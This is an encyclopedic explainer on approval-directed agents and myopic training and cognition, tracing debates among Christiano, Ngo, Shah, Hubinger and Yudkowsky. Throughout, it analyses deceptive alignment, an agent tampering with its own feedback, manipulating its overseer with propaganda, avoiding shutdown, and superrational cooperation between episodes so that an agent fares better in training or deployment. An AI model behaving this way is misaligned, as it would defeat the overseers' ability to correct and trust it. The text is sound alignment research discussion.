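# Myopia and approval-based training of AI

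## Approval-directed agents and the two meanings of myopia

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that takes whichever action its overseer, the person or system that scores its actions, would rate most highly. Most writing on advanced AI instead assumes a system that picks actions to advance a goal. Safety researchers have long worried that a capable system of this kind could end up working against its users if its goal were slightly wrong. Approval-direction is an attempt to get useful behaviour without giving the system a goal, and it has led to a long argument about myopia, or short-sightedness. Researchers use "myopia" for both a way of training an AI and a way of thinking that an AI might have, and either can occur without the other.

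### Arthur and Hugh

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who later helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, proposed the idea in a December 2014 essay, *Approval directed agents*. In the essay, an artificial agent called Arthur estimates before each action how a human called Hugh would rate every option if he considered it at length, and then takes the option with the highest expected rating. This procedure would be nearly a program already if a machine could answer questions in ordinary language. For each possible action, Arthur would ask the machine how good Hugh would say the action is, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think.

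In chess, a goal-directed Arthur plays the move most likely to win, while an approval-directed Arthur plays the move that Hugh would call good after long thought. The approval-directed Arthur does not play a brilliant sacrifice if Hugh would never see its point.

Christiano nevertheless expected approval-direction to keep most of the benefits of goal-directed behaviour while being "easier to define and more robust to errors". It is easier to define because it asks less of the overseer. To say which outcomes are good, Hugh would in principle have to be able to evaluate the entire future of the universe, which is much harder than judging one action. Christiano later illustrated this with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. For the agent to choose well, the overseer does not need to find out where the diamond is, only which box is the better bet given what the agent knows. A simple agent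 can therefore start with a simple overseer, and the two can become more capable together.

As an example of an error, Christiano imagined an apathetic Hugh who rates proposed actions only superficially. The resulting agent is lackadaisical, and Hugh soon notices. A wrong goal is worse, because a system that pursues it has a reason to hide the mistake from anyone who might correct it. A wrong goal can also be permanent, whereas an approval-directed agent will change its own design whenever Hugh would approve of the change. Christiano said that all this seemed likely, and he listed ways it could fail. For example, the overseer might be badly specified and approve of whatever looks reasonable to the real Hugh.

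Christiano accepted a version of the worry that Arthur can be no smarter than Hugh. An action has to look good to both, so the quality of the decisions is limited by "the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability". But he replied that the Hugh who matters is hypothetical and has advantages the real Hugh lacks. The hypothetical Hugh can think about a decision for much longer than would be practical if he had to make it himself, and he can use assistants, powerful computers and hindsight. He can also judge smaller steps, such as a chess program's choices about which line to examine next, instead of its final move. A system that makes billions of these small choices well could be much smarter than Hugh. Arthur can also help by advising Hugh or overseeing a more powerful successor. Even if Arthur ends up no smarter than Hugh, the approach saves labour because one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs.

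In a later, more concrete version, the system acts without review most of the time. Occasionally, at random, it sends a description of its proposed action to a human operator, who scores it between −1 and 1 with the help of other approval-directed assistants. Training pushes the system towards the actions that would score best if the operator reviewed them, so a few ratings can guide many unreviewed actions. The explainer *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* compares the score to the rating from 1 to 5 that people would give an action if they had just seen the AI take it.

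Christiano later grouped approval-directed agents into a wider family he called act-based agents. The family also includes systems that imitate what the user would do and systems that learn the user's narrow, near-term preferences. In chess, for example, an act-based agent would act on a preference such as "castling looks best here" rather than on the user's wish to win the game or live a fulfilling life. All act-based agents have only as much foresight as the user, a drawback that Christiano thought was also the source of their robustness.

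### Where the foresight comes from

That foresight enters through the ratings. Christiano advised Hugh to rate one action above another if he expects it to have better consequences, but this needs some care when Arthur is unsure what Hugh knows. Suppose Arthur is about to drive over a bridge, puts the chance of collapse at 1%, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, driving on has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping has one of 0.01, so Arthur drives on. Christiano suggested that Hugh should reward only what was sensible given Arthur's information, or let the ratings reflect the stakes, and probably do both. If Hugh instead gives 0 for driving onto a failing bridge, 0.995 for stopping unnecessarily, and 1 for the correct choice, driving on still has an expected rating of 0.99, but stopping now has one slightly above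 0.995, so Arthur stops.

The vocabulary of reinforcement learning makes it easier to see what Hugh has taken on. In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it is in some state *s*, takes an action *a* and receives a number, the reward, and training makes the actions that brought more reward more likely. Ordinarily later rewards count as well, so what the agent learns to maximise is a sum:

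r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count.

An agent emails a supplier to ask for a lower price. It can write a careful email, which gets a yes half the time, or a curt one, which gets a yes one time in five. The reply comes three steps later. In the first case, the overseer waits for the reply and gives a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for everything else. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the careful email has a value of 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 0.36, and the curt one about 0.15. These are values of the Q-function, which gives the expected total discounted reward from taking an action in a state and acting optimally afterwards. The overseer only needs to recognise a yes, not to know what persuades suppliers. The learning algorithm has to trace the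 yes back to the wording of the email rather than to whatever the agent did in the meantime. This is called credit assignment, and it usually takes many trials.

If γ is 0, every term after r₀ vanishes. Both emails get no reward when sent, so the agent has no reason to prefer the careful one. The only remedy is for the overseer to score the email as it is sent. An overseer who judges well might give the careful email 0.5 and the curt one 0.2, but these scores are forecasts of the reply, so the overseer has to do the credit assignment in advance.

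Approval-direction leads to this setting. Arthur takes the available action with the highest rating, and later ratings don't count in an action's favour. If training added up Hugh's ratings over time, it could reward an action for making Hugh more generous later, and Arthur would then have acquired the goal of getting high ratings. Christiano contrasted Arthur, who tries to predict Hugh's judgments but doesn't try to manipulate them, with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its total reward. Because later ratings don't count, the approval function M(s,a), which gives the score for action *a* in state *s* at the time the agent takes it, must already reflect anything the agent is to learn about the future.

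Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper whose title stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, write the score as a sum of two parts:

r(s,a) = rᴵ(s,a) + rᴬ(s,a)

rᴵ is the action's immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In the email example, rᴵ is zero, so the entire reward comes from rᴬ. According to the paper, an overseer may in practice give one number without separating the two.

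### Training and thinking

Myopic training reinforces each action only by its own immediate score, which is the same as using a discount factor of 0. This limits which scores reinforce an action, but not how far ahead the overseer looks when scoring it. The definition also depends on what counts as a step. For Farquhar and colleagues, a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could react to, so writing a long email is a single step, however much thought goes into it.

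An agent has myopic cognition if it does not choose actions for their long-term consequences, however it was trained. This is harder to pin down because it concerns what goes on inside the agent. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher writing as evhub (2019), described a myopic agent in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* as one that considers only how best to answer the single question in front of it. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) distinguished a model that chooses its output by some fixed standard, such as closeness to what a certain human would say, from one that chooses its output by the consequences. Under either description, a myopic agent may know a great deal about the future. Asked for the price of copper in ten years, it can reason about mines and demand a decade ahead, but it does not slant its answer to influence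 the price.

An agent can be trained myopically without thinking myopically. For example, an overseer might score each of a chess program's moves immediately, by how much it improves the chances of winning. The discount factor would be 0, so the training would be fully myopic. But to find moves that score well, the program would have to work out how the opponent will reply and what it could play next, and training would reinforce this planning because it earns better scores. Farquhar and colleagues say that agents with myopic training can still follow policies that work over longer horizons, and compare them to language models, which learn to predict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time but write coherent paragraphs. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2023 report on whether AIs will fake good behaviour in training, likewise counts short training episodes "aimed at inducing long-term optimization"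 among the ways to train a model towards long-term goals.

The chess program's good scores don't show why it plans ahead. It may do so only to predict the overseer's score, or it may have developed the goal of winning and choose each move to achieve it. Both versions play the same moves as long as the moves that score higher are also the ones more likely to win.

Christiano had noticed a form of this problem in 2014. Arthur might run a calculation because it helps predict Hugh's ratings, and would then be pursuing a goal internally. Christiano suggested making the internal steps approval-directed too, so that Arthur runs the calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. He thought the most important question to follow up was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent agent this way without reintroducing goals.

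The opposite combination is just as possible. Suppose the email agent is trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with γ close to 1, and is rewarded only when a contract is signed months later. It may learn only to answer within the hour and thank people by name. Those habits survived training because they led to contracts, but the agent does not think about contracts when it follows them. *Approval directed agents* says that heuristics work this way in general. The designer or the learning process picks a rule because it serves the goal, and afterwards the system just follows the rule. One could tell this agent from a planner by finding a client who hates quick replies. A planner that knew of the dislike would wait, while the agent with the habit would still answer within the hour.

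### HCH, amplification and deceptive alignment

The later debate also relies on an idealised overseer that Christiano called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, Hugh answers questions with the help of a machine, which answers exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the same machine. The result is an endless tree of Hughs, each able to pass parts of a question to others.

Two training schemes aim for something like this with real models. Hubinger writes Amp(M) for a human who answers questions with access to a model M. In imitative amplification, developers repeatedly train M to match the answers of Amp(M), and with perfect training the result would be HCH. In approval-based amplification, M gives its own answer, Amp(M) rates it, and M learns to get high ratings. This second scheme is closer to Arthur and Hugh, and its limit is in general a different tree from HCH, with approval-seeking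 models between the humans.

In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different aim later. This requires that the model have something to gain from cooperating now and defecting afterwards. Hubinger wants myopic cognition because a model that never weighs such later gains would have no motive to deceive. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, doubts that myopic training is worthwhile, because the overseer has to predict the results of the model's actions. For example, an overseer who must rate an email before the reply arrives has to know in advance which emails work.

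## Myopic training: Ngo's case against it and Shah's defence

In an essay published in July 2020, Ngo argued that myopic training makes it much harder to train a useful agent, and that nobody had identified a clear safety benefit. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised new work in the *Alignment Newsletter*, replied in the comments. He agreed about the difficulty but thought it worth accepting, because mistakes in approval do less damage than mistakes in reward.

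### The cost of judging in advance

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top human players at Go, learned from a reward for winning the game, which a few lines of code can compute. Under myopic training, someone would have had to score each move as the program made it, including moves whose advantages no human yet understood. Ngo thought this would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades. An overseer who scores actions immediately has to foresee every mechanism that the agent is supposed to learn, and so has to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps much more.

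Shah replied that someone has to predict long-run effects, since nobody can wait a hundred years to score one action. If the agent makes the predictions, people need some reason to trust that it will choose what they would call good. Shah knew of no good way to ensure this, so he preferred to leave the predictions to the overseer. Ngo had already granted that plans lasting decades require forecasts under any kind of training. But he expected most training to take place in simulation, where it is easy to play a plan out to the end. After deployment, developers could still reward an agent for something it did a week or a month earlier. Shah's reply therefore works for the slowest plans, but many tasks produce results within minutes or weeks.

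Shah also thought that amplification or debate could make the overseer more capable than the agent. In debate, two models argue in front of a judge, and Shah treated the judge and one debater together as the overseer of the other debater. Such an overseer is too slow to use directly, so it trains a faster agent. That agent could still surpass any unaided human and find new strategies, if the overseer would have found them too. Shah conceded that if the agent has to become more capable than its overseer, myopic training probably has little or no advantage.

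Ngo also considered amplification important, but he asked why an amplified overseer should give approval rather than rewards. With rewards, the overseer could judge a speech after hearing the audience's reaction, instead of judging the draft, and could correct earlier scores that proved wrong. It could also put less effort into each score, which matters because Ngo expected evaluation to be by far the most resource-intensive part of amplification.

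Ngo made a partial exception for judging thoughts, because an overseer who can read an agent's reasoning might see immediately that the agent is planning to manipulate someone. He argued that hindsight helps even then. If the agent changes its plan as soon as the overseer pays closer attention, the original plan was probably manipulative, and a later penalty would discourage similar plans. He added that preventing bad thoughts does not teach an agent to do anything useful.

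Shah suggested letting the agent finish a whole sequence of actions before the overseer scores each one separately, using hindsight. Ngo called this semi-myopia. In the email example, the overseer would read the supplier's reply before scoring the email. The discount factor stays at 0, but the score reflects what actually happened. Shah noted that most deep reinforcement learning algorithms already wait until the end of a sequence before they learn from it, so the change would be small.

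Ngo agreed that semi-myopia would reduce the handicap but objected that it would make manipulation possible again. Suppose an agent takes ten steps that together convince the overseer that the resulting situation is wonderful. If the overseer looks at the whole sequence before scoring, all ten steps get high scores and training reinforces them, just as it would if the tenth step had brought a large reward. The overseer has done the credit assignment that the algorithm would otherwise have done. Shah accepted that anyone worried about manipulation over ten steps should not wait ten steps before scoring. Waiting longer therefore gives the overseer more hindsight but less protection against manipulation.

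### Approval as a Q-function

Ngo next argued that myopic training does not by itself prevent dangerous long-term plans. Suppose developers train one agent in the ordinary way on some reward function. They train a second agent myopically, scoring each action by the Q-function for the same reward function, which includes the reward expected later. Both agents do well by working out which actions lead to high future reward, so training encourages the same planning in both.

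The argument also works in reverse. By definition, the Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best action that follows. Ngo put the approval function M in place of the Q-function and solved for the reward:

R(s,a,s′) = M(s,a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′,a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the last term is γ times the highest approval available there. For any approval function M, the optimal Q-function of this reward is M. Ordinary training on R and myopic training on M therefore favour the same actions.

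For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent makes two choices before the episode ends. On the first step, the overseer's approval is 8 for action *a* and 3 for action *b*. On the second step, the best approval available is 5 after *a* and 9 after *b*. Nothing follows the second step, so the reward there equals the approval.

| | Action *a* | Action *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Approval at the start | 8 | 3 |
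| Best approval on the second step | 5 | 9 |
| Matching first-step reward | 8 − 0.9 × 5 = 3.5 | 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −5.1 |
| Q-value at the start | 3.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 8 | −5.1 + 0.9 × 9 = 3 |

The Q-values equal the original approvals. The first-step reward for *b* is negative because it has to offset the 9 that follows, which would otherwise draw an ordinary learner towards *b*.

Shah accepted the mathematics, at least where the agent has few enough actions to check them all, but he saw no reason to make the conversion, because an overseer who gives approval has already done the credit assignment. The conversion undoes that work, and the agent then has to do it again. Ngo agreed that myopic training would work better if the conversion were the only change. He saw an advantage in rewards only if the overseer also used later evidence to correct its scores.

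Alex Turner, who studies when reinforcement learning leads agents to seek power, objected that the equivalence also holds for an agent that behaves at random. If every action in every state gets a random score and the agent always takes the highest-scoring action, the formula converts the scores into a reward function for which this random behaviour is optimal. Turner held that optimal policies for most reward functions seek power, but this is no reason to expect power-seeking from an agent that behaves at random. A reward function built from approval scores need not resemble the ones people usually write. It can reward the action itself, and Turner noted that a reward that depends only on outcomes cannot reproduce every approval function. He concluded that any argument about approval has to consider how the overseer arrives at the scores.

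### Tampering with the scores

The equivalence fails if the agent can interfere with its own feedback. Suppose the agent in the example can raise all feedback after *b* by 10 through tampering. The best feedback on the second step is then 19 instead of 9. For an ordinary learner, *b* is now worth −5.1 + 0.9 × 19 = 12, which is more than 8, so it switches to *b*. The myopic learner still compares 8 with 3 and keeps *a*. Ngo conceded this difference, writing that a myopic agent might learn to tamper in some states but should not systematically seek out states with inflated feedback.

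He nevertheless thought the difference would matter little in practice. If developers take even basic precautions, an agent is very unlikely to stumble on a way to change its training code and then learn from the extra reward. An agent that does tamper will have done so knowingly and intentionally, and to cause serious trouble it would also have to stop people from shutting it down. Ngo saw the real problem as keeping those intentions from forming, and he did not expect a discount factor of 0 to help much. He also doubted that an agent's goals would change when it learned how its training works, because they would be largely set by then, but he called this line of thought very speculative.

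This argument depends on tampering being difficult. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020), which Ngo co-wrote, describes a case where it might not be. A personal assistant that regularly asks its user for a satisfaction rating could learn to make the user easier to satisfy, without changing any code.

The paper also shows that myopic training is not enough when an action can corrupt its own score. If taking *b* immediately adds 10 to the score for *b*, the myopic learner gets 13 for *b* and 8 for *a*, so it chooses *b*. One remedy is for the overseer to score each action before the agent takes it, but then the agent has to wait for a human at every step.

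Uesato and colleagues propose decoupled approval, a method without this delay. At each step the agent samples two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer about the other, and training uses only the score for the action it asked about. Suppose the agent carries out *b* half the time, and doing so adds 10 to whatever score comes back. The average score is then 8 + 5 = 13 when the agent asks about *a* and 3 + 5 = 8 when it asks about *b*. Both averages are 5 too high, so *a* still leads by 5. Uesato and colleagues prove that, in the version that adjusts the policy directly, the expected update is the same as it would be without tampering.

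The proof requires that tampering shift the scores for all questions by the same amount, and the paper acknowledges that many realistic forms of corruption do not work this way. For example, an agent that persuades the overseer that *b* is a good idea raises the score for *b* alone. In a simulated 3D environment, standard algorithms learned to tamper, while agents with decoupled approval avoided it and still performed the task well. The approval in these experiments came from a program that could always identify the best action. The results therefore support decoupling as a defence against some tampering, but they do not address Ngo's complaint that accurate approval is hard to provide.

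### Manipulating the overseer

Ngo took manipulation of people more seriously, because an agent could easily begin it by accident. If an ordinary agent manipulates its overseer slightly and gets more reward, training reinforces the behaviour and may shape the agent's long-term goals. But he leaned towards thinking that a myopic agent would have the same problem if it were competitive, meaning about as capable as an AI built without the restriction. To train such an agent for long tasks, the overseer has to predict accurately how each action serves long-term goals. This requires predicting what the agent will do next, and that prediction may influence the overseer.

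Ngo's example is an agent that learns to write bestselling novels. Its developers let it write only one paragraph at a time, assuming that a single paragraph is too short to manipulate anyone. The agent plans a good novel that also contains a lot of pro-AI propaganda. The overseer judges the first paragraph by predicting the rest of the book, and so reads the propaganda in advance. The propaganda sways the overseer, who gives the paragraph a slightly higher score. Training then reinforces the planning behind the paragraph, even though the agent has written nothing else.

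Ngo argued that the overseer could not simply predict that the book will contain propaganda and ignore what the propaganda will say, because the overseer would have to examine it closely to know whether it helped the book sell. The overseer also can't skip the dangerous passages, because Ngo's example assumes that the overseer cannot tell in advance which passages will be manipulative. Otherwise, there would be no need for myopic training.

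Ngo argued that if the overseer's forecast is too vague to recreate the propaganda, it is also too vague to reward any plan that relies on details of that kind. If an agent is building a rocket in simulation, for example, the overseer can approve of making particular nuts and bolts only if it knows months ahead that they will be needed. Ngo thought that engineering generally depends more on exact details than persuasion does. A forecast good enough to train a capable engineer would therefore probably be good enough to reproduce the manipulation, though he did not rule out one that could do only the first.

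This argument assumes that the overseer judges an action by imagining the future in detail, but an experienced editor can often tell that a first paragraph is good without imagining the rest of the book. Ngo could answer that such judgments are not accurate enough to train an agent that outperforms the editor. Hubinger objected that the argument does not apply to an agent that only imitates its overseer, because nobody scores its actions by their consequences. Ngo called this reasonable but did not expect imitative amplification to be competitive.

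### Small errors in reward and in approval

Shah's main defence was that small errors in a reward function can give an agent an incentive to cause a catastrophe, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. Simple reward functions tend to encourage convergent instrumental subgoals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, which help with almost any goal. Approval encourages these only if the overseer thinks they are the right thing to do.

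An error in reward can grow over time. Suppose a reward function gives 0.1 too much for an action that an agent can repeat forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total error is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.99² + … = 10, which may be enough to make the agent abandon its task. If an overseer's approval of an action is 0.1 too high, the error stays at 0.1 each time, and it changes the agent's choice only when two actions score within 0.1 of each other.

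Shah's example was a boat-racing game in which a program received points for hitting targets along the course. The boat went in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, instead of finishing the race. Shah said that approval would have prevented this because no human would have approved of the circling, but he conceded that a human giving rewards by hand would probably have prevented it too. The example therefore mainly shows the value of using human judgement instead of an automatic score. To argue from it for approval specifically, Shah had to add that people are better at giving approval than at giving rewards.

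Ngo answered with the example of an agent that collects berries. If the agent is rewarded for each berry, it has reason to acquire power, because power helps it collect more. It has the same reason if an overseer instead approves of each action according to how many berries it is likely to bring, as long as the overseer predicts well. Ngo thought that most approval functions are safe only because they don't teach an agent to do anything difficult. He also thought that a small mistake in the process that produces the approval scores could affect a great many of them.

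Shah replied that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries would disapprove, and the agent would stop. Ngo said that a reward function could penalise the same behaviour if the overseer noticed it. He allowed that myopic training might be useful for forcing overseers to keep watching, but he doubted that anyone would accept its drawbacks for that reason.

The two kinds of training do differ when the agent could benefit from hiding what it does from the overseer. Abram Demski, another safety researcher in the discussion, observed that a myopic berry-collecting agent gains no approval for building something that will help it fool its human judge later. An ordinary agent might build it, because the higher rewards that result can outweigh the effort. Myopic training loses this advantage if the overseer's scores already count those future gains, as they would if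 the overseer copied the Q-function of an agent that seeks long-term approval.

Turner made a related point with an agent whose task is to give him a fun day. An agent that maximises a flawed measure of his fun might take over the world. If he instead approves individual actions that he thinks will lead to a fun adventure, a dangerous plan would need many separate approvals. Ngo replied that the approvals are not really separate, because the overseer judges every action by the same expected result.

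Ngo and Shah agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic cognition. Shah thought it particularly unlikely to do so in generally intelligent systems, and he did not count myopic cognition among the main benefits of myopic training. He later helped to test such training experimentally in a paper with Farquhar and colleagues.

They still disagreed about whether people can approve of actions without estimating the outcomes. Shah thought that people mostly follow habits and rules of thumb, and predict consequences only when they face something new. For example, most people reject killing one person and using the organs to save five others, and Shah doubted that they reach this view by comparing outcomes. Ngo thought that people naturally judge by results, especially when an agent proposes a strategy they have never seen. He argued that if an overseer has to predict the results anyway,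 it would be easier and more accurate to wait and look at them. He also asked how anyone could train an agent to play superhuman Go without assigning values to outcomes. He raised the possibility of rewarding good steps of reasoning without considering where they lead, but thought this would be very hard. Shah again proposed amplification and debate, and Ngo said that the answer would depend on how an amplified overseer reaches its judgments.

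## Myopic cognition: Hubinger's case and its difficulties

Shah defended myopic training because he trusted human approval more than human-designed rewards. He did not expect this training to change how an agent thinks, which was Hubinger's main concern. Hubinger found it plausible that a non-myopic training procedure could produce a myopic agent, and he would have been content with such an agent.

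### The argument from deception

Hubinger argued in his August 2019 essay that deceptive alignment makes sense only for a model that acts for the sake of later gains, which a myopic agent does not do. If developers could verify that a model is myopic, they would therefore know that it is not deceiving them.

The difficulty is verifying that a model is myopic. A deceptive model behaves well whenever it might be under test, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about its motives. Hubinger pointed out that one has to test every possible input to verify a claim about behaviour, but can verify a claim about a model's mechanism just by inspecting the model. He therefore wanted a description of myopia in terms of a model's internal workings, simple enough for a human with AI assistance to check.

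His candidate was a "stop gradient". In machine-learning code, this is an instruction that prevents training from adjusting a model through one part of a calculation. Hubinger used the term for a similar limit on the model's own search. He assumed that a capable model has a picture of the world and searches it for the output that best serves some objective. A stop gradient marks off part of this picture that the model can use in its search but does not try to influence. In the copper example, that part would include the future price.

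Hubinger argued that ordinary agents already have a limit of this kind. A traveller whose map shows a bridge that does not exist corrects the map rather than building a bridge to match it. He took this as a sign that stop gradients are common enough for training to find them. The example offers only limited support, because correcting the map helps with almost any goal, so training favours it, whereas ignoring later consequences often hinders an agent.

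Another difficulty is that a model that stays within the limit could still find a plan, or write a program, that does not. Hubinger called this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee", and suggested that the model would also have to prefer that whatever its search produces stay within the same limit.

A model verified to be myopic could still misunderstand its task or have a harmful objective, so Hubinger proposed to combine myopia with a task that is safe to do well, such as imitative amplification, and with adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make the model misbehave and train it on them. Adversarial training can correct a model that fails openly, and myopia was meant to deal with models that hide their failures.

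One commenter doubted that a short horizon would help, because a system that cares only about the next second would still use up the world's resources in the first half of that second if doing so helped it in the other half. On this view, a short horizon is safe only if nothing terrible can happen within it. The definition of myopia that Hubinger came to prefer does not mention time.

### A goal about the output

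In a discussion with Demski, Hubinger distinguished goals about the world, goals about the agent's own experience and goals about its output. An agent with a goal about the world has a reason to gather resources. So does an agent that cares only about its experience, since it could use the resources to run simulations of itself having the right experiences. Hubinger wanted an agent that cares only about its output and not about the output's effects. For example, a forecaster who wants to be proved right has a reason to make the forecast come true, but one who only wants to give the best forecast does not.

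The output here has to be the mathematical result of the program's computation. Another commenter noted that an agent that cares about the physical record of its result in memory cells has a goal about the world.

Demski worried that anyone can rewrite a goal about the world as a goal about outputs. Suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as possible, and expects 3 from output A and 7 from output B. A second agent wants to choose the output with the highest score, where A scores 3 and B scores 7. The second agent's goal is only about outputs, yet it chooses B for the same reason as the first. Ngo had used the same conversion for training, where the scores were values of a Q-function.

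Demski guessed that Hubinger would exclude such cases by requiring the goal to be simple. Hubinger replied that simplicity was not quite the right test. He wanted an agent that scores an output without basing the score on its effects. Myopia then depends on how the agent arrives at its scores. Two agents could agree on the score of every output, one by comparing it with a template and the other by predicting its effects, and only the first would be myopic. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to know what the difference looks like inside a model. In *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), Mark Xu and Hubinger wrote that it was still unclear precisely what myopic cognition is.

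An agent that meets the definition can still affect the world. If publishing a forecast changes the outcome, several forecasts might each come true once published, and the agent has to pick one. Hubinger was not very concerned about this as long as the agent does not pick one to serve some hidden aim.

### Imitation instead of approval

Hubinger preferred a model that imitates HCH to one that maximises approval, partly because approval-based amplification does not necessarily lead to HCH. He also objected that an overseer who gives approval must read the model's output first, so the output can influence its own score. In imitative amplification, the overseer writes an answer independently, and a formula measures how far the model's answer is from the overseer's. Hubinger compared this to a counterfactual oracle, a proposed question-answering system that receives a score only when nobody reads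 its answer.

In Ngo's example of the novel, an overseer absorbs propaganda by predicting the rest of the model's book. With imitation, the overseer would write an opening paragraph without seeing the model's, and the model would score well only if its paragraph was similar. The overseer might think hard about what sells, but only to improve their own paragraph. The model's plan to include propaganda therefore couldn't raise its score unless the overseer would have written propaganda too.

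Hubinger added that imitation needs myopia to work well. The human whom the model imitates consults the model, so a model optimizing for accuracy over many rounds would benefit from making that human easier to predict. For example, it could return a blank answer so that it only has to predict an unaided human. A myopic model tries to match the assisted human as closely as possible in every round, and the result is closer to HCH and much more capable.

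Besides doubting that imitation would be competitive, Ngo asked in 2021 why a model trained to imitate HCH would not acquire HCH's long-term goals. The model has to do HCH's long-term planning anyway to imitate it, and wanting what HCH wants seemed to him more natural to learn than wanting to resemble HCH. Hubinger agreed that training on imitation alone would probably produce a model with some other goal that happened to fit the training data, and said this was why his plan had further steps.

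Demski doubted that imitation should count as myopic. An agent that learns, one step at a time, to copy a far-sighted Q-learning agent ends up acting as that agent does. Hubinger answered that the two differ internally. For instance, the copy reproduces the original's odd habits, which an agent pursuing the reward directly would not. But a faithful copy also reproduces any dangerous plans, so Hubinger's case depends on HCH being safe to copy.

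Demski suggested asking how errors spread. Random, independent errors in a model's copies of HCH's answers would do little harm. An error that spreads through the tree could do a great deal of harm, for example if many later answers relied on one wrong conclusion about human values. This is close to Shah's reason for preferring approval to reward, but here it is an argument against some forms of imitation.

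### The exchange with Yudkowsky

In November 2021, Hubinger published a plan for building safe advanced AI with existing kinds of machine learning. Researchers would first describe a simple, natural class of agents that can do whatever people want from advanced AI but never have a reason to deceive. They would then develop a way to check whether a non-deceptive model belongs to this class. Developers would steer a model into the class before it is capable of deception and use a training procedure that keeps it there, so the check would never have to work on a deceptive model.

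Hubinger guessed that the check would be the hardest part. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk who is pessimistic about alignment, thought the difficulty lay in the first step. He compared discussing the rest of the plan to discussing what to do after belling the cat. His test case was designing a system of molecular machines that must have coherent physical effects over hours and days. He considered this work far-sighted. It did not matter to him whether the AI's parts looked short-sighted, since its transistors contain no models of the future either. Another participant summed this up, with Yudkowsky's endorsement, as a conservation law: if a plan succeeds in producing chosen effects far in the future, something must have reasoned about those effects.

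Hubinger agreed with this too, writing that any competitive myopic agent would have to understand long-term reasoning fully. He disputed the purpose of that reasoning. An imitator of HCH would work out what a molecular machine does over several days only to predict which design HCH would produce, and it would choose the design closest to HCH's.

A commenter arguing from Yudkowsky's position replied that useful planning and deception come from the same kind of reasoning, so a copy good enough to preserve the planning would also preserve any deception in the original. Hubinger proposed copying something that does not deceive. His example was HCH, and the only reason not to run it directly is that it would be far too slow. He conceded that HCH is probably not capable enough for a task like Yudkowsky's and suggested stronger targets. One was to output the hypothesis with the highest value of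 HCH's prior probability for it times the likelihood of the data if it is true.

Yudkowsky also objected that real imitations are imperfect, and that their flaws become deadly when people use them for vast amounts of work. Hubinger thought this was a fair criticism of proposals that rely on imitation alone, because a model that behaves like a trustworthy person in training may have quite different aims. His plan required a model that is actually trying to imitate.

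They still disagreed about whether such a model is natural to find. One critic argued that imitating a person requires so much strategic thought that the imitator is already close to a system that schemes for its own ends. Ngo asked separately why myopia would be more natural than obedience to humans. Hubinger answered that people already know how to build weak myopic optimisers, whereas nobody knows how to build even a weak one that obeys humans. This is some evidence that myopia is a simple idea, but Yudkowsky's objection was about powerful systems.

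Hubinger offered LCDT as a proof of concept. It is a variant of causal decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action with the best effects. An LCDT agent assumes that its action cannot influence any other agent, including people. The email agent from earlier would assume that a careful email and a curt one are equally likely to get a yes, because the supplier is an agent. For the same reason, it would see no point in deceiving its overseer. Such an agent is of little use in dealing with people, so Hubinger meant it to simulate something like HCH instead. A critic agreed that LCDT removes the incentive to deceive but expected it to be "too broken to do anything useful". A simulation of HCH would itself contain parts that count as agents, and the LCDT agent would assume that it could not change them. Another weakness, which Hubinger acknowledged, is that LCDT needs a definition of "agent",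 making it less simple and natural than he wanted.

### The button

LCDT has to rule out more than ordinary scheming, because an agent that cares only about the present can still act as if it cared about the future. Xu and Hubinger showed this with a button. An agent that presses it gets +1 in the current episode, meaning one self-contained run of a task, and −10 in the next. An agent that refrains gives up reward now for the sake of later reward, as a deceptive model does, so the developers want an agent that reliably presses. Suppose that a different agent acts in each episode and cares only about its own reward. This reward depends partly on what its predecessor did:

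| | Predecessor pressed | Predecessor refrained |
|---|---|---|
| Agent presses | 1 − 10 = −9 | 1 |
| Agent refrains | −10 | 0 |

Pressing is better by 1 in either column. But all the agents reason in much the same way, and they know it. An agent that decides to press can infer that its predecessor probably pressed too, which leaves it with −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, and it gets 0. Refraining now looks better by 9, although the agent still cares only about its own episode. The agents do not have to be exact copies. If *q* is the probability that the predecessor made the same choice, pressing is worth 1 − 10*q* and refraining is worth −10(1 − *q*), so refraining is better when *q* is above 0.55. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning superrationality. Xu and Hubinger suggested that in a real training run the agents might be cooperating to survive without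 large changes or to reach deployment.

Uncertainty about its own position can have the same effect on an agent. In another version of the example, pressing lowers the reward of every agent after step 1000 by 10, instead of the reward of the next agent. An agent that knows it is at step 5 presses. If an agent does not know its step and has probability *p* of being past step 1000, pressing is worth 1 − 10*p* on average and refraining is worth 0, so it refrains whenever *p* is above 10%. Similarly, a model that cannot tell whether it is in training or in deployment might deceive because it may already be the model that benefits from the deception.

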